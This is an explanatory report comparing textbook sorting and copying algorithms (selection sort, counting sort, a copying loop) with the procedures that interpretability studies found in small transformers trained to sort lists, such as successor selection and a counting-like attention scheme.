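# How the list-sorting and copying procedures learned by transformers differ from textbook algorithms

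## What do textbook sorting and copying procedures do, and what do they guarantee?

A sorting procedure takes a list such as [8, 3, 5] and returns [3, 5, 8]. Computer science students learn such procedures early because they are short and can be proved correct. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can also learn to sort lists, but nobody writes the steps for it. Researchers show it many lists with the right answers, and an automatic process adjusts the network's numerical weights until its own answers match. Several groups have trained small transformers to sort or copy and then worked out from the weights what the networks compute. This report calls whatever the network computes its *learned procedure*.

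### The two conditions on a sort

*Introduction to Algorithms*, the standard textbook by Thomas Cormen and colleagues, defines sorting only by its input and output. The input is a sequence of n numbers, and the output is a rearrangement (permutation) of them in which no number is smaller than the one before it. The book calls an algorithm correct if it halts with the right output on every possible input, so a sorting program that fails on even one list is incorrect.

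A sorting procedure must return a list that is in order and is a rearrangement of its input. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. For example, a program that always prints [0, 0, 0] meets the first, and one that returns [8, 3, 5] unchanged meets the second. The difficulty is in meeting both at once, and a proof of correctness has to cover both.

### Selection sort, and why it always works

Selection sort is about the plainest method there is. Write A[i] for the item in place i of a list A:

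```
for i = 1 to n − 1
    find the smallest item among A[i], ..., A[n]
    swap it with A[i]
```

On [8, 3, 5], the first pass starts with 8 as the smallest item so far. It compares 3 with 8, so 3 becomes the smallest so far, and then compares 5 with 3, which changes nothing. Swapping 3 with 8 gives [3, 8, 5]. The second pass compares 5 with 8 and swaps them, which gives [3, 5, 8]. There is no third pass because the version of the method in the textbook's *Exercise 2.2-2* stops after filling n − 1 places, when the remaining item must be the largest. Sorting three items takes three comparisons, and sorting n items takes n(n − 1)/2, which for long lists is well above what the best methods need.

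The book's first edition has a different version of the exercise in its opening chapter, *Introduction*, where the program writes the smallest item into the first place of a second list B, the second smallest into the second place, and so on. This older version is closer to what a transformer does, because a transformer also leaves its input unchanged and writes the answer somewhere else.

To prove that selection sort works, one looks for a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass through the loop. The Monash University notes *Sorting* give the invariant in a code comment, which states that at the start of pass i, the first i − 1 items are in order and none of them is larger than any later item. *Introduction to Algorithms* requires three properties of an invariant, which it calls initialization, maintenance and termination.

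- Initialization: before the first pass the front section is empty, so there is nothing in it to be out of order.
- Maintenance: suppose the statement holds at the start of pass i. The pass moves the smallest remaining item, m, to place i. Since m came from the rest of the list, it is at least as large as everything in front of it, and the longer front section is still in order. Since m was the smallest of the rest, nothing behind it is smaller. So the statement holds at the start of pass i + 1.
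- Termination: after n − 1 passes the first n − 1 items are in order and none of them exceeds the last one. The whole list is in order.

The middle step depends on the pass finding the smallest remaining item. This follows from a second, inner invariant: after each comparison, the item marked as smallest is the smallest of those examined so far.

The argument doesn't depend on the values 8, 3 and 5 or on the list's length, so it also holds for a list of ten million numbers that nobody has ever sorted. No amount of testing can give that guarantee.

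So far this proves only the first condition, that the output is in order. The second condition is that the output has the same elements as the input. *Correctness of Selection Sort* (Jeltsch, 2017) proves this in two sentences, because the program changes its data only by swapping, and a swap neither adds nor removes an element. The second condition would hold even if a programmer reversed the comparison by mistake. The program would then turn [8, 3, 5] into [8, 5, 3], which is in the wrong order but has the same elements.

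Some sorts temporarily overwrite items in the list and have to restore them. Insertion sort, the first method taught in *Introduction to Algorithms*, works the way many people arrange a hand of cards. It takes the next item and shifts larger ones to the right until there is room for it. On [8, 3, 5], it saves the 3 in a variable and copies the 8 one place to the right, so the list briefly reads [8, 8, 5]. The next step writes the 3 into first place, which restores the original contents. The book's invariant for insertion sort therefore has to include both that the front section consists of the items originally there and that they are in sorted order.

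### Sorting by counting

A sorting procedure can also work out where each item belongs and put it there directly. *Sorting by Counting* (2013), course notes from the College of Saint Rose, describes comparison counting, which counts how many other items are smaller than each item. That count, called the item's rank, is its position in the output, numbered from zero. In [8, 3, 5], two items are smaller than 8, none is smaller than 3 and one is smaller than 5, so their ranks are 2, 0 and 1. The program writes each item into the position given by its rank, which produces [3, 5, 8].

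Both conditions follow from the ranks. If x is smaller than y, everything smaller than x is also smaller than y, and so is x itself. Therefore y has a higher rank and goes later in the list. If all n items differ, their ranks are the numbers from 0 to n − 1 with none repeated, so each item gets its own place. Two equal items, such as two 3s, have the same number of smaller items and would go in the same place. The usual remedy is to compare each pair once and add one to the count of exactly one of the two, even when they tie.

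Comparison counting and selection sort both make n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. In comparison counting, no comparison depends on the outcome of another, so the program could make them in any order or all at the same time. Selection sort, by contrast, can't start its second pass until it has finished the first.

Counting sort, despite the similar name, compares nothing. *Introduction to Algorithms* treats it in a chapter called *Sorting in Linear Time*, which assumes that every item is a whole number between 1 and some known limit k. The program keeps one counter for each possible value. With k = 8, the list [8, 3, 5] produces these counters:

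| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The tally records how often each value occurs. The running total for a value is the number of items less than or equal to it, which gives the item's place in the output, counting from one. The program then goes through the input from back to front. For the input 8, 3, 5, it finds a total of 2 for the value 5 and writes 5 into second place, then finds 1 for 3 and writes 3 into first place, and finally finds 3 for 8 and writes 8 into third place.

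Counting sort handles repeated values by lowering a value's total by one each time it writes an item with that value. Given [8, 3, 5, 3], the total for 3 is 2, so the last 3 goes into second place. The total then drops to 1, so the other 3 goes into first place. Equal items therefore keep their original order, a property called stability.

Counting sort's running time grows with n + k, where n is the number of items and k is the number of possible values. The lower limit on the number of comparisons doesn't apply, because the program uses each value as an address in a table and never compares two items. However, it needs the range of values in advance. If it has eight counters, for the values 1 to 8, it can't record a 9.

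### The copying loop

Copying a list is simpler still:

```
for i = 1 to n
    B[i] = A[i]
```

For A = [8, 3, 5], the loop writes 8, then 3, then 5 to B. Its invariant is that at the start of pass i, the first i − 1 items of B match those of A. When the loop ends, i is n + 1, so all n items match. This guarantee is stricter than the one for sorting because the copy must have the same items in the same order.

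The program stores a single number, the index i, and raises it by one on each pass. The index alone determines what the program reads next, regardless of the values in the list. The repeated 8 in [8, 3, 8, 5] causes no difficulty, because the loop reads whatever is in place 3 and doesn't need to find "the item after 8".

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer takes as input a row of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In the sorting experiments, a token is usually one whole number or a marker such as SEP, which separates the input list from the answer. The transformer has no variables, loop counter or list that it can rearrange. Most work on learned sorting relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

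The model first turns each token into a vector, a row of perhaps a few dozen numbers in the smallest models. It then applies its layers in a fixed order, and each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The vector at each position is therefore a running sum of the original token's vector and the layers' outputs so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information from earlier layers to later ones. A full layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Many of the small sorters have only attention. At the end, the model converts the vector at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and predicts the token with the highest logit. One run through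 all the layers is called a forward pass.

A transformer combines information from different list items in its attention layers. Each attention layer contains one or more heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector.

1. It multiplies the query of the current position with the key of every position it may draw on, which gives one attention score per pair.
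2. It passes the scores through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are the attention weights: positive shares that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and adds a transformed version of this sum to the vector at the current position.

Suppose a model has just output 3 while sorting [8, 3, 5], and the position of that 3 gives scores of 2, 0 and 4 to the input items 8, 3 and 5. (This example ignores the scores it also computes for SEP and for itself.) Raising e to these powers gives about 7.4, 1 and 54.6. Dividing each by their total, 63, gives weights of 0.117 for the 8, 0.016 for the 3 and 0.867 for the 5. Doubling all three scores raises the weight on the 5 to about 0.98. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1, however far apart the scores are, whereas the test "is 5 smaller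 than 8?" in selection sort has only two possible results.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work separates into two parts that can be studied independently. The QK circuit, named after queries and keys, determines the scores and therefore where the head attends. The OV circuit, named after outputs and values, determines how an attended token affects the logits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that full attention to a token raises that token's logit by 10 and doesn't change the others. The weights above then add about 1.2 to the logit for 8, 0.2 to the logit for 3 and 8.7 to the logit for 5, and the model predicts 5. To justify the separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once, recording all the attention weights, and then running it again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only model, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

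In a one-layer model of this kind, each circuit amounts to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to read. For a model that sorts the digits 0 to 9, it has about a hundred, so a researcher can print and read it. In a two-layer model, the second layer's scores also depend on what the first layer has added to the vectors, so a table of token pairs no longer captures everything.

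### One item at a time, or all at once

Most learned sorters produce their answer one token at a time. For the list [8, 3, 5] the complete training sequence is

```
8 3 5 SEP 3 5 8
```

and the model has to predict each token after SEP from the tokens before it. At SEP the right prediction is 3, at 3 it is 5, and at 5 it is 8. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, use this format with lists of 16 different numbers. Attention in these models is causal, which means that a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Otherwise the model could read the answer off the next token.

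When generating output, such a model runs once for each item. The first pass produces a 3, which the user's program appends to the sequence. The second pass takes in the longer sequence and produces a 5. The output so far is the only record of progress, so it partly serves the purpose of the counter i in a loop. In training, one pass is enough because the sequence already contains the correct answer, so the model can make all its predictions at once.

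In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained tiny one-layer sorting models, both of this kind and of a kind that gives the whole answer in one pass. In the one-pass version, attention is bidirectional, so every position can use information from every other, and the model outputs the sorted list at the input positions. For the input 8, 3, 5, it should predict 3 at the first position, 5 at the second and 8 at the third. The position that holds the 8 must therefore predict the smallest item in the list, with no earlier output to use. Qi and Zhong ignored the predictions at the markers before and after the list.

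### What training rewards

Both kinds of model start from random weights. For each batch of lists, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the output. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and draws the next batch. Gatmiry and colleagues repeated this 60,000 times with 4,096 new lists each time, or about 246 million lists in total. This is a tiny fraction of the possible lists, since there are more than 10^18 ways to choose 16 different numbers from the first hundred, even ignoring order.

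The loss depends only on the probabilities of the correct tokens. It has no term for comparing, swapping or counting, or for either of the two conditions on a sort. Any computation that puts high probability on the right tokens for the sampled lists therefore achieves a low loss, and kinds of list that are rare in the sample have little influence on the weights. For example, Qi and Zhong's first one-at-a-time model, trained on digits drawn evenly from 0 to 9, did poorly on lists with many repeats, so they had to change how they generated lists to include more of these cases.

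Their all-at-once model sorted every list correctly in its first tests, but in a million more lists they found two that it got wrong. Given [9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9], the model returned [0, 5, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9]. The output is in order, but it is missing one 9 and contains a 5 that was not in the input. Selection sort could not have made this mistake even with broken comparisons, because swaps only rearrange the numbers already in the list.

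## How does a trained transformer sort without swapping anything?

A transformer that writes its answer one token at a time can sort by repeatedly finding the smallest input number that is larger than the last number it wrote. At the separator token (SEP), it hasn't written any numbers yet, so it finds the smallest number in the list. We can call this procedure *successor selection*. Several groups have found it in models trained on lists without repeats, and a single attention head is enough to do it.

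### How one head finds the next number

Each row of the head's QK table corresponds to a possible last output. In the row for 3, the number 4 has the highest score or close to it, and the scores fall as the numbers get larger. The number 3 and everything below it have low scores. In the OV circuit, each token mostly raises its own logit. The QK circuit therefore directs attention to the next number in order, and the OV circuit copies that number to the output.

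The scores in the following example are invented for illustration. Suppose that a number exceeding the last output by d gets a score of 7 − d, that every other token gets 0, and that SEP acts as if the last output had been 0. After writing 3, the model has five tokens in view:

| Token in view | 8 | 3 | 5 | SEP | 3 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| e to the power of the score | 7.4 | 1 | 148.4 | 1 | 1 |
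| Attention weight | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.935 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

If full attention to a token adds 10 to its logit, the logits are about 9.3 for 5, 0.5 for 8 and 0.1 for 3, so the model predicts 5. The same scoring rule gives the other two steps. At SEP, 86% of the attention goes to the 3, and after the 5, 92% goes to the 8.

The 3 appears twice in this table, once as input and once as output, but the head doesn't need to tell the two apart. As Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) explain in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, no number the model has written so far is larger than its last output, so any larger number must come from the unsorted list.

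The invented rule can fail when the gap between two numbers is wide. Given [10, 1], the model first writes 1. The 10 is larger by 9, so it now gets a score of −2, which is below the 0 that both 1s get, and the model would write 1 again. Better-chosen scores would avoid this, but training would favor them only if wide gaps occurred often enough in the training lists.

### Successor selection in attention-only models

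In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained a model to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 14. The model had one attention head, no MLP and about 15,000 parameters. It correctly sorted all 3,003 possible selections of ten numbers. Each selection can be given in about 3.6 million orders, too many to test them all, but the weights suggest that the order makes little difference, because an input number's position had hardly any effect on its attention score.

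Perfect accuracy is weak evidence of how the model sorts. Training used about five million lists, so each selection of numbers appeared about 1,700 times on average, and a large enough network could have memorized the answers. Better evidence comes from the QK and OV circuits, which Qi and Zhong printed as tables. In the QK table, numbers larger than the last output had the high scores, and the smaller of these generally scored higher. In the OV table, the largest values were on the diagonal, which means each number mainly raised its own logit.

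In Qi and Zhong's description, attention first filters out every number that isn't larger than the last output, and the model then picks the smallest remaining number. The filter in the weights is flawed, because for a given last output q, the table scored q itself higher than any number that was larger by 6 or more. Neighbours in the sorted list can differ by at most 6, since only five of the fifteen numbers are missing. A difference of 6 occurs in only nine selections, those where the five missing numbers are consecutive and have list numbers on both sides. The model's highest loss was on one of these, the list of 0 and the numbers from 6 to 14. It still sorted all nine correctly, and Qi and Zhong think the most likely reason is that it had seen all of them in training.

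*One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, by MatthewBaggins, independently reports the same pattern in a one-layer model, which attended to unsorted numbers larger than the current one and gave more weight to the closer ones. The pattern was clearest in models with one head. Models with more heads developed more complicated procedures.

Later in 2023, the interpretability researcher Callum McDougall set a one-layer, two-head sorting model as a public puzzle and then published a solution. He found that the QK circuit makes each number attend mainly to the next larger one and that the OV circuit copies the attended number. Both heads do this, each for a different part of the number range. He also noticed that the model can predict the right number even when most of the attention goes to a wrong one.

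Urdshals and Urdshals retrained this model on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50 and examined how the scores fall off. Suppose the sorted list contains 10, 12 and 15, and the model has just written 10. The OV circuit would copy 12 and 15 about equally strongly, so the outcome depends on how much attention each gets. If the scores in the row for 10 fall in a straight line, the scores for 12 and 15 differ by 3 times the slope, because the numbers are 3 apart. With a slope of 1, the 12 gets about 20 times as much attention as the 15. If the list contained 12 and 13 instead, the 12 would get only 2.7 times as much as the 13, whereas in selection sort the size of the gap makes no difference.

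This model also did worse on wide gaps. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK tables into regions and measured the average loss in each. The regions that matter only for wide gaps were used in about 1% of training cases and had average losses between 0.30 and 0.62. Regions near the diagonal, where the next number is close to the last one, had average losses between 0.02 and 0.04. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.55 for the correct number, and a loss of 0.03 to about 0.97.

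Some of the two-layer sorters that Gatmiry and colleagues trained follow the same basic pattern as one-layer models. The last output attends most strongly to the next number in order and partly to larger ones.

### A sorting program extracted from a trained model

In all these cases, people examined the weights and recognized a pattern. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a largely automatic method. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method translates a trained model into a program in D-RASP, a variant of RASP, and then removes every part of the program that has little effect on the output.

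Their sorting model had one layer with one head, followed by an MLP, so it was not attention-only. It trained on lists of up to 50 different numbers from a vocabulary of 150. A marker called BOS opens each sequence, and the model has to write another marker, EOS, when the sorted list is complete:

```
BOS 10 15 4 9 SEP 4 9 10 15 EOS
```

The extracted program has five lines. In everyday notation, it does the following at each output position:

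```
1  scores = row of a learned table for the last output
2  blend  = all tokens in view, weighted by softmax(scores)
3  choice = sharpen(blend)
4  logits = choice
5  predict the next token from the logits
```

Lines 1 and 2 are the attention head. The table in line 1 has its highest entries where a number is slightly larger than the last output, and the entries fall off from there. The row for SEP favours the smallest number. Line 2 produces a list of shares, one for each token in the vocabulary. After the model has written 9, these might be 0.75 for 10, 0.15 for 15 and small amounts for the other tokens in view. (These shares are invented.)

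Line 3, the MLP, sharpens the blurred result by raising the largest share and suppressing the others, so that little besides the 10 remains. Huang and colleagues couldn't replace this line with a ready-made operation from their library, so they ran sample inputs through it and inspected the results. Line 4 passes the sharpened result on unchanged as logits, which line 5 turns into a prediction.

The MLP also signals the end of the list. After the model has written 15, no larger number is left. The table's scores for numbers up to and including the last output are all very similar, so attention spreads over all the available tokens. The MLP responds to this spread-out blend by giving EOS the highest logit. In the sample inputs, EOS also had a high logit when BOS had a large share of the attention. The model therefore stops when no next number stands out, whereas selection sort stops when its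 counter reaches the end of the list. Qi and Zhong's model and McDougall's model didn't have to learn when to stop, because their lists had a fixed length and training ignored the prediction after the last number.

The program is short, but it describes the model imperfectly. With unneeded parts removed, it agreed with the model on 95% of test lists, counting a list only if every predicted token matched. After the remaining simplifications, agreement was 90%. Most of the program's complexity is in its first line. A programmer could write "the smallest number larger than the last output" as a short rule, but the program has to store a table with a separate score for each pair of tokens, more than 22,000 in all.

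Oddly, the model sorted 97.8% of lists correctly at the lengths it had trained on, but 100% of lists with 51 to 150 numbers. Wide gaps between numbers may explain the difference. Five numbers drawn from 150 lie about 25 apart on average, while a list of 150 different numbers uses the whole vocabulary, so every gap is 1. If this model shares the attention-only models' weakness with wide gaps, short lists are harder for it than long ones.

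### Successor selection compared with selection sort

Both procedures pick out the items in order, from the smallest to the largest, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Selection sort | Successor selection |
|---|---|---|
| What each step finds | The smallest item in the unsorted part | The smallest number larger than the last output |
| How it finds it | One comparison after another | One score for every token in view, all at once |
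| What it does with the item | Swaps it into place | Writes a copy at the end of the sequence |
| Where it searches | A region that shrinks with each pass | The whole sequence, which grows with each step |
| How it avoids used items | The search starts after the sorted section | Used items are no longer larger than the last output |
| Record of progress | The counter i and the rearranged list | The last output |

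Successor selection does more total work than selection sort. The head computes a score for every token in view, which for [8, 3, 5] means four scores at SEP, five after the 3 and six after the 5. That makes 15 scores, compared with three comparisons in selection sort. For ten numbers, the head computes 155 scores, compared with 45 comparisons. A transformer computes all the scores for one step in parallel, so the extra work doesn't add steps.

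In successor selection, nothing marks a number as used. After the model has written 3 and 5, both numbers are still in the input, and the head scores them again at the next step. It excludes them only because neither is larger than 5. The program that Huang and colleagues extracted uses the value of each token and never its position, so it handles [8, 3, 5] and [5, 8, 3] in the same way.

Successor selection handles mistakes differently from selection sort because the last output is its only record of progress. If the model skips 5 and writes 8 directly after 3, it then searches only for numbers above 8, so 5 never appears in the output. If selection sort picked the wrong minimum in one pass, 5 would remain in the unsorted part of the list and still end up somewhere in the result. Writing a number that was never in the list does less damage. If the model writes an extra 4, the smallest number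 larger than 4 is still 5, and the model continues correctly. The output is then in order, but the extra 4 means it isn't a rearrangement of the input.

### Why repeated values are a problem

The sorted version of [8, 3, 3, 5] is [3, 3, 5, 8], so the model should write 3 after the first 3 and 5 after the second. Successor selection uses only the input and the last output, which are the same at both steps, so it picks the same number both times. If it picks the smallest number *larger than* the last output, it writes 5 after the first 3 and returns [3, 5, 8], with one 3 missing. If it picks the smallest number *at least as large as* the last output, it writes 3 forever.

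A real head has slightly more information, because each 3 the model writes adds another 3 to the tokens in view. But if the head scores tokens only by their value, it has three 3s in view after the first output and four after the second. The total share of attention on 3 therefore grows with every copy, even though it should drop once the model has written enough 3s.

To handle repeats, the model has to know how many copies of a number are still due. Qi and Zhong wrote out a rule that works this out from the output position:

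1. Count the places in the output that are still empty.
2. Count the input numbers that are larger than the last output.
3. If there are at least as many larger numbers as empty places, write the smallest larger number. Otherwise, write the last output again.

In the example, three places are empty after the first 3, but only two input numbers, 5 and 8, are larger, so the rule gives another 3. That leaves two places for the two larger numbers, so the next output is 5. This works, but it requires two counts and a comparison between them in addition to successor selection.

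Qi and Zhong suspected that their one-at-a-time model for repeated digits combined a rule like this with a method based on counting. The model sorted 98.6% of random lists correctly, and 96.8% of lists generated to include more repeats. One of its mistakes is what we would expect from the argument above. Given six 8s and four 9s, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s, switching from 8 to 9 one step too late.

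Researchers found plain successor selection only in models trained on lists without repeats. Their results don't show that a transformer trained on ordinary lists, where values can repeat, would learn the same procedure.

### A model that can only swap

None of these models had any way to swap elements, so the task format alone could explain why they didn't. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a version of the task in which the only permitted move was swapping two neighbours.

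Each list contained the numbers from 1 to 6, or from 1 to 8, in random order. The transformer took the list as input and output a position, and a surrounding program swapped the number there with the one after it. This repeated with each new list until the numbers were in order or the program had made 1,000 swaps. Reinforcement learning used rewards, not examples of correct moves, to adjust the weights and make successful moves more likely. The transformer received a reward of 1 when a swap completed the sorted list and lost 0.001 for every other swap. The models were again very small, with one attention head and no MLP. Bhalla and colleagues trained 475 of them, with embedding dimensions (the number of values in each token's vector) ranging from 2 to 128.

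The researchers tested the model on every possible order of the numbers (720 for six numbers and 40,320 for eight) and checked whether it chose a correct swap. Among models with an embedding dimension above 16, 99.2% reached perfect accuracy on lists of six, but only 37.4% did on lists of eight.

Bhalla and colleagues then looked at the attention scores at the last position, the only one from which a model of this kind can attend to the whole list. These scores tended to follow the size of the numbers, so together they reflected the order of the entire list. The model usually chose the pair of neighbours whose scores differed most.

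The list [3, 2, 4, 1] shows how this differs from bubble sort, the textbook method that swaps neighbours. Bubble sort starts at the left and swaps 3 and 2 because they are in the wrong order. If the model's scores are exactly proportional to the numbers, the largest drop is from 4 to 1, so the model swaps these two first and gets [3, 2, 1, 4]. If larger numbers always had higher scores, this rule could never choose a bad swap, because a drop in the scores would mean that the larger number is on the left.

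In models with larger embeddings and near-perfect accuracy, the measured scores put about 87% of all pairs of numbers in the right order for lists of six, and about 78% for lists of eight. Random scores would order 50% correctly. The models chose the swap with the largest difference in 76% to 77% of cases, and one of the two largest in more than 92%. So about a quarter of the moves didn't follow the simple rule, even though these models nearly always chose a correct swap. Something else in the weights must account for those moves.

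The task format therefore explains at least part of the difference from textbook sorts, since models swap when they can do nothing else. They appear to choose each swap by scoring the whole list at once and picking the place where the scores differ most. This has more in common with successor selection than with bubble sort, which goes through the list one pair at a time. The experiment provides less evidence about selection sort, which needs to swap items that are far apart. Bhalla and colleagues leave models that can swap any two items to future work.

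Swapping also guarantees, as in selection sort, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, even if the swaps are badly chosen. Successor selection lacks this guarantee, among others. However, the list might still be in the wrong order after 1,000 swaps.

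## Do any learned sorters work like counting sort?

The all-at-once model that Qi and Zhong trained on digits from 0 to 9, with repeats allowed, comes close to working like counting sort. It can't use successor selection because it has no previous output to work from. At the position for the k-th item of the sorted list (counting from zero), it has to find that item directly from the input.

The lists had one to ten digits. The model used bidirectional attention but was otherwise built like the one for lists without repeats. Its vectors had 56 entries.

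### A function that peaks at the right number

For a list of n items a_0, a_1 and so on, Qi and Zhong define two functions of a candidate output x:

```
f(x)   = min(0, a_0 − x) + min(0, a_1 − x) + ... + min(0, a_(n−1) − x)
f_k(x) = f(x) + (k + 0.5) · x
```

They claim that, mathematically, the k-th item of the sorted list is the x with the highest f_k(x). They also claim that the trained model's ten logits at position k are roughly f_k(0) to f_k(9), up to scaling.

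The first claim has a short proof. The term min(0, a − x) is 0 as long as x is no larger than a, and beyond that it falls by 1 with every step. Moving from x to x + 1 therefore lowers f by 1 for every list item that is at most x. The other part of f_k rises by k + 0.5 at every step. So

```
f_k(x + 1) − f_k(x) = k + 0.5 − (number of items ≤ x)
```

Drawn as a continuous line, f_k has a slope at x of k + 0.5 minus the number of items below x.

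Let s be the k-th item. If x is smaller than s, only the k items before s can be at most x, so the step up from x is at least +0.5. If x is equal to s or larger, at least k + 1 items are at most x, namely s and the k items before it, so the step is at most −0.5. The function therefore rises until s and falls after it, which puts its peak at s. Without the extra half, a step could be exactly 0, and two values would tie for the top score.

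Nothing in this proof requires the items to be different. For [2, 2, 5], the values up to x = 7 are:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items ≤ x | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −9 | −12 |
| f_0(x) | 0 | 0.5 | **1** | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 | −6 | −8.5 |
| f_1(x) | 0 | 1.5 | **3** | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| f_2(x) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | **6.5** | 6 | 5.5 |

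The peaks are at 2, 2 and 5, which is the sorted list. At x = 2 the count jumps from 0 to 2, passing both k = 0 and k = 1, so the function peaks at 2 for both places. Successor selection fails on repeated values, but this method works because the two places have different values of k.

Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already designed an equivalent score by hand in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*. Their method, NeuralSort, scores each item s for place k by taking (2k + 1 − n) · s and subtracting the distances from s to all the items. (They count places from the largest item down, but the formula here is converted to count up from zero.) Since min(0, d) is half of d − |d|, the score equals 2f_k(s) minus the sum of the list, and subtracting the same sum from every score doesn't change which item scores highest. For the middle place of [2, 2, 5],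 the first term is 0, so the highest score goes to the item with the smallest total distance to the others. That total is 3 for each 2 and 6 for the 5.

Grover and colleagues wanted a sorting step that would work inside a neural network during training. An ordinary sort provides no gradient for training, so they replaced the choice of the highest score with a softmax.

NeuralSort scores only the items in the list, so any item it picks was in the input. The trained model scores all ten digits, including absent ones, so a small error in the logits could make it output a digit that was never in the list. In the last row of the table, the scores for 4 and 6 are each only 0.5 below the score for the correct 5.

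### How attention computes the function

To test the second claim, Qi and Zhong looked for each part of the formula in the weights.

The OV circuit supplies the terms min(0, a − x). Qi and Zhong calculated how each digit would affect the logits if it received all the attention. Plotted across the ten possible outputs, each digit's effect is roughly two straight lines that meet in a peak at the digit itself. The two slopes are the same for every digit.

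These lines rise toward the peak, whereas min(0, a − x) is flat there. The difference is harmless in principle, because a fixed term elsewhere in the model could cancel it. Attention weights always sum to 1, so adding the same rising line to every token's effect adds exactly that line to the logits, however long the list is.

Attention adds the bent lines together. At most output positions, it gives the digits 0 to 8 nearly equal weight, whichever token is at that position in the input. Each item therefore contributes about equally to the sum, and a digit that occurs twice is added twice.

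The start marker, BOS, supplies the term (k + 0.5) · x. Attention to BOS raises the logits of larger digits more than those of smaller ones, and the ratio of attention on BOS to attention on the digits grows with the output position. When Qi and Zhong plotted this ratio for positions 1 to 9, the points lay close to a straight line, as the formula requires.

There are two exceptions. First, the digit 9 gets less attention than the others. Qi and Zhong think this is probably because min(0, 9 − x) is 0 for every possible output, so dropping the 9s from the sum changes nothing. They also suggest that 9 and BOS could partly substitute for each other, since the effects of both rise steadily from 0 to 9. Second, the model seems to attend more to smaller digits only for the first output position, which is a way to find the minimum without counting.

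The three parts fit together well, and Qi and Zhong call their interpretation complete. But it relies on approximate patterns in the weights, and they don't measure how often the model's output differs from the exact formula's. The outputs sometimes differ, because the formula sorts every list correctly and the model occasionally fails.

### How far the likeness to counting sort goes

The tallies, running totals and places of counting sort all have a counterpart in the learned procedure:

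| Counting sort | Learned procedure |
|---|---|
| Goes through the list once to make the tally | Gives nearly equal attention to all items |
| Running total for value x | Subtracted from k + 0.5 in the step from x to x + 1 |
| Tally for value x | How sharply the summed line bends at x |
| Place in the output | Attention to the start marker |
| Writes the item into its place | Predicts the digit with the highest logit |

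Whether f_k rises or falls at x depends on the number of items that are at most x, which is the running total in counting sort. For [2, 2, 5], the slope of the summed line drops by 2 at the value 2 and by 1 at the value 5. These drops match counting sort's tallies of how many times each value appears.

The textbook program looks up the place for each item, while the model finds the item for each place. A programmer could also write counting sort the model's way. For each place k, the program would go up through the running totals until it reached the first one larger than k. With [2, 2, 5] and k = 2, the totals for the values 0 to 4 are 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the search continues to the value 5, where the total is 3. f_k peaks at the same value, but the model computes all ten logits at once rather than searching through them in order.

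The model represents counts only as differences between logits. It doesn't store a whole number, such as 2, for a later step to read. According to *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024), attention can produce an explicit tally if a transformer's vectors have more entries than its vocabulary has tokens, because each token can then have its own entry. Qi and Zhong's model had room for such a tally, since its vectors had 56 entries and there are only ten digits.

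Both methods need a limited range of values. Counting sort can allocate more counters for a list with larger numbers, but the model's range is fixed in its weights, which have a bent line for each digit from 0 to 9 and none for 10.

A larger difference is that attention computes averages, and counting sort needs sums. If a head attends equally to every item in [2, 5], each value gets half of the attention. The same is true of [2, 2, 5, 5], even though the second item is 5 in the first list and 2 in the second list. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) uses this to prove that a transformer without position information or causal masking can't count. Such a transformer preserves only the ratio of the tokens, so it can't distinguish the sequences 10 and 1100.

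The start marker solves this problem because there is always exactly one. Suppose its line rises by 1 per digit and, for k = 1, it gets 1.5 times as much attention as each item. (These numbers are invented.)

- In [2, 5], each item gets a weight of 0.29 and the marker gets 0.43. Going from 2 to 3 changes the logit by 0.43 − 0.29 = +0.14, and the logits keep rising until 5.
- In [2, 2, 5, 5], each item gets 0.18 and the marker gets 0.27. The two 2s together have 0.36, so the same step changes the logit by 0.27 − 0.36 = −0.09, and the peak is at 2.

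Both answers are correct. The model doesn't need to convert its averages back into sums, because dividing all ten logits by the same number doesn't change which one is highest.

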